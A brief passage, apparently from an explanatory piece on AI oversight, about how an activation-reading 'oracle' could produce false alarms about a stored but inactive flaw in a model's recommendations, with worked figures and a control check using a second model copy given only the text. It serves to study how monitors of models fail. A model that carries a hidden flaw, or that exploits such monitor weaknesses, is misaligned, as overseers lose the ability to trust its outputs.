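If the oracle did this in half of the 910 recommendations where the flaw was stored but inactive, it would raise 455 false alarms. Even with 45 true alarms, only 9% of the 500 total would be correct. To check for this, the overseer could give a second copy of the model the text of each recommendation, without the activations, and ask it the same question. If that copy mentioned the flaw for the same recommendations as the oracle, the oracle's answers would be no evidence that the flaw had been active in any of them.
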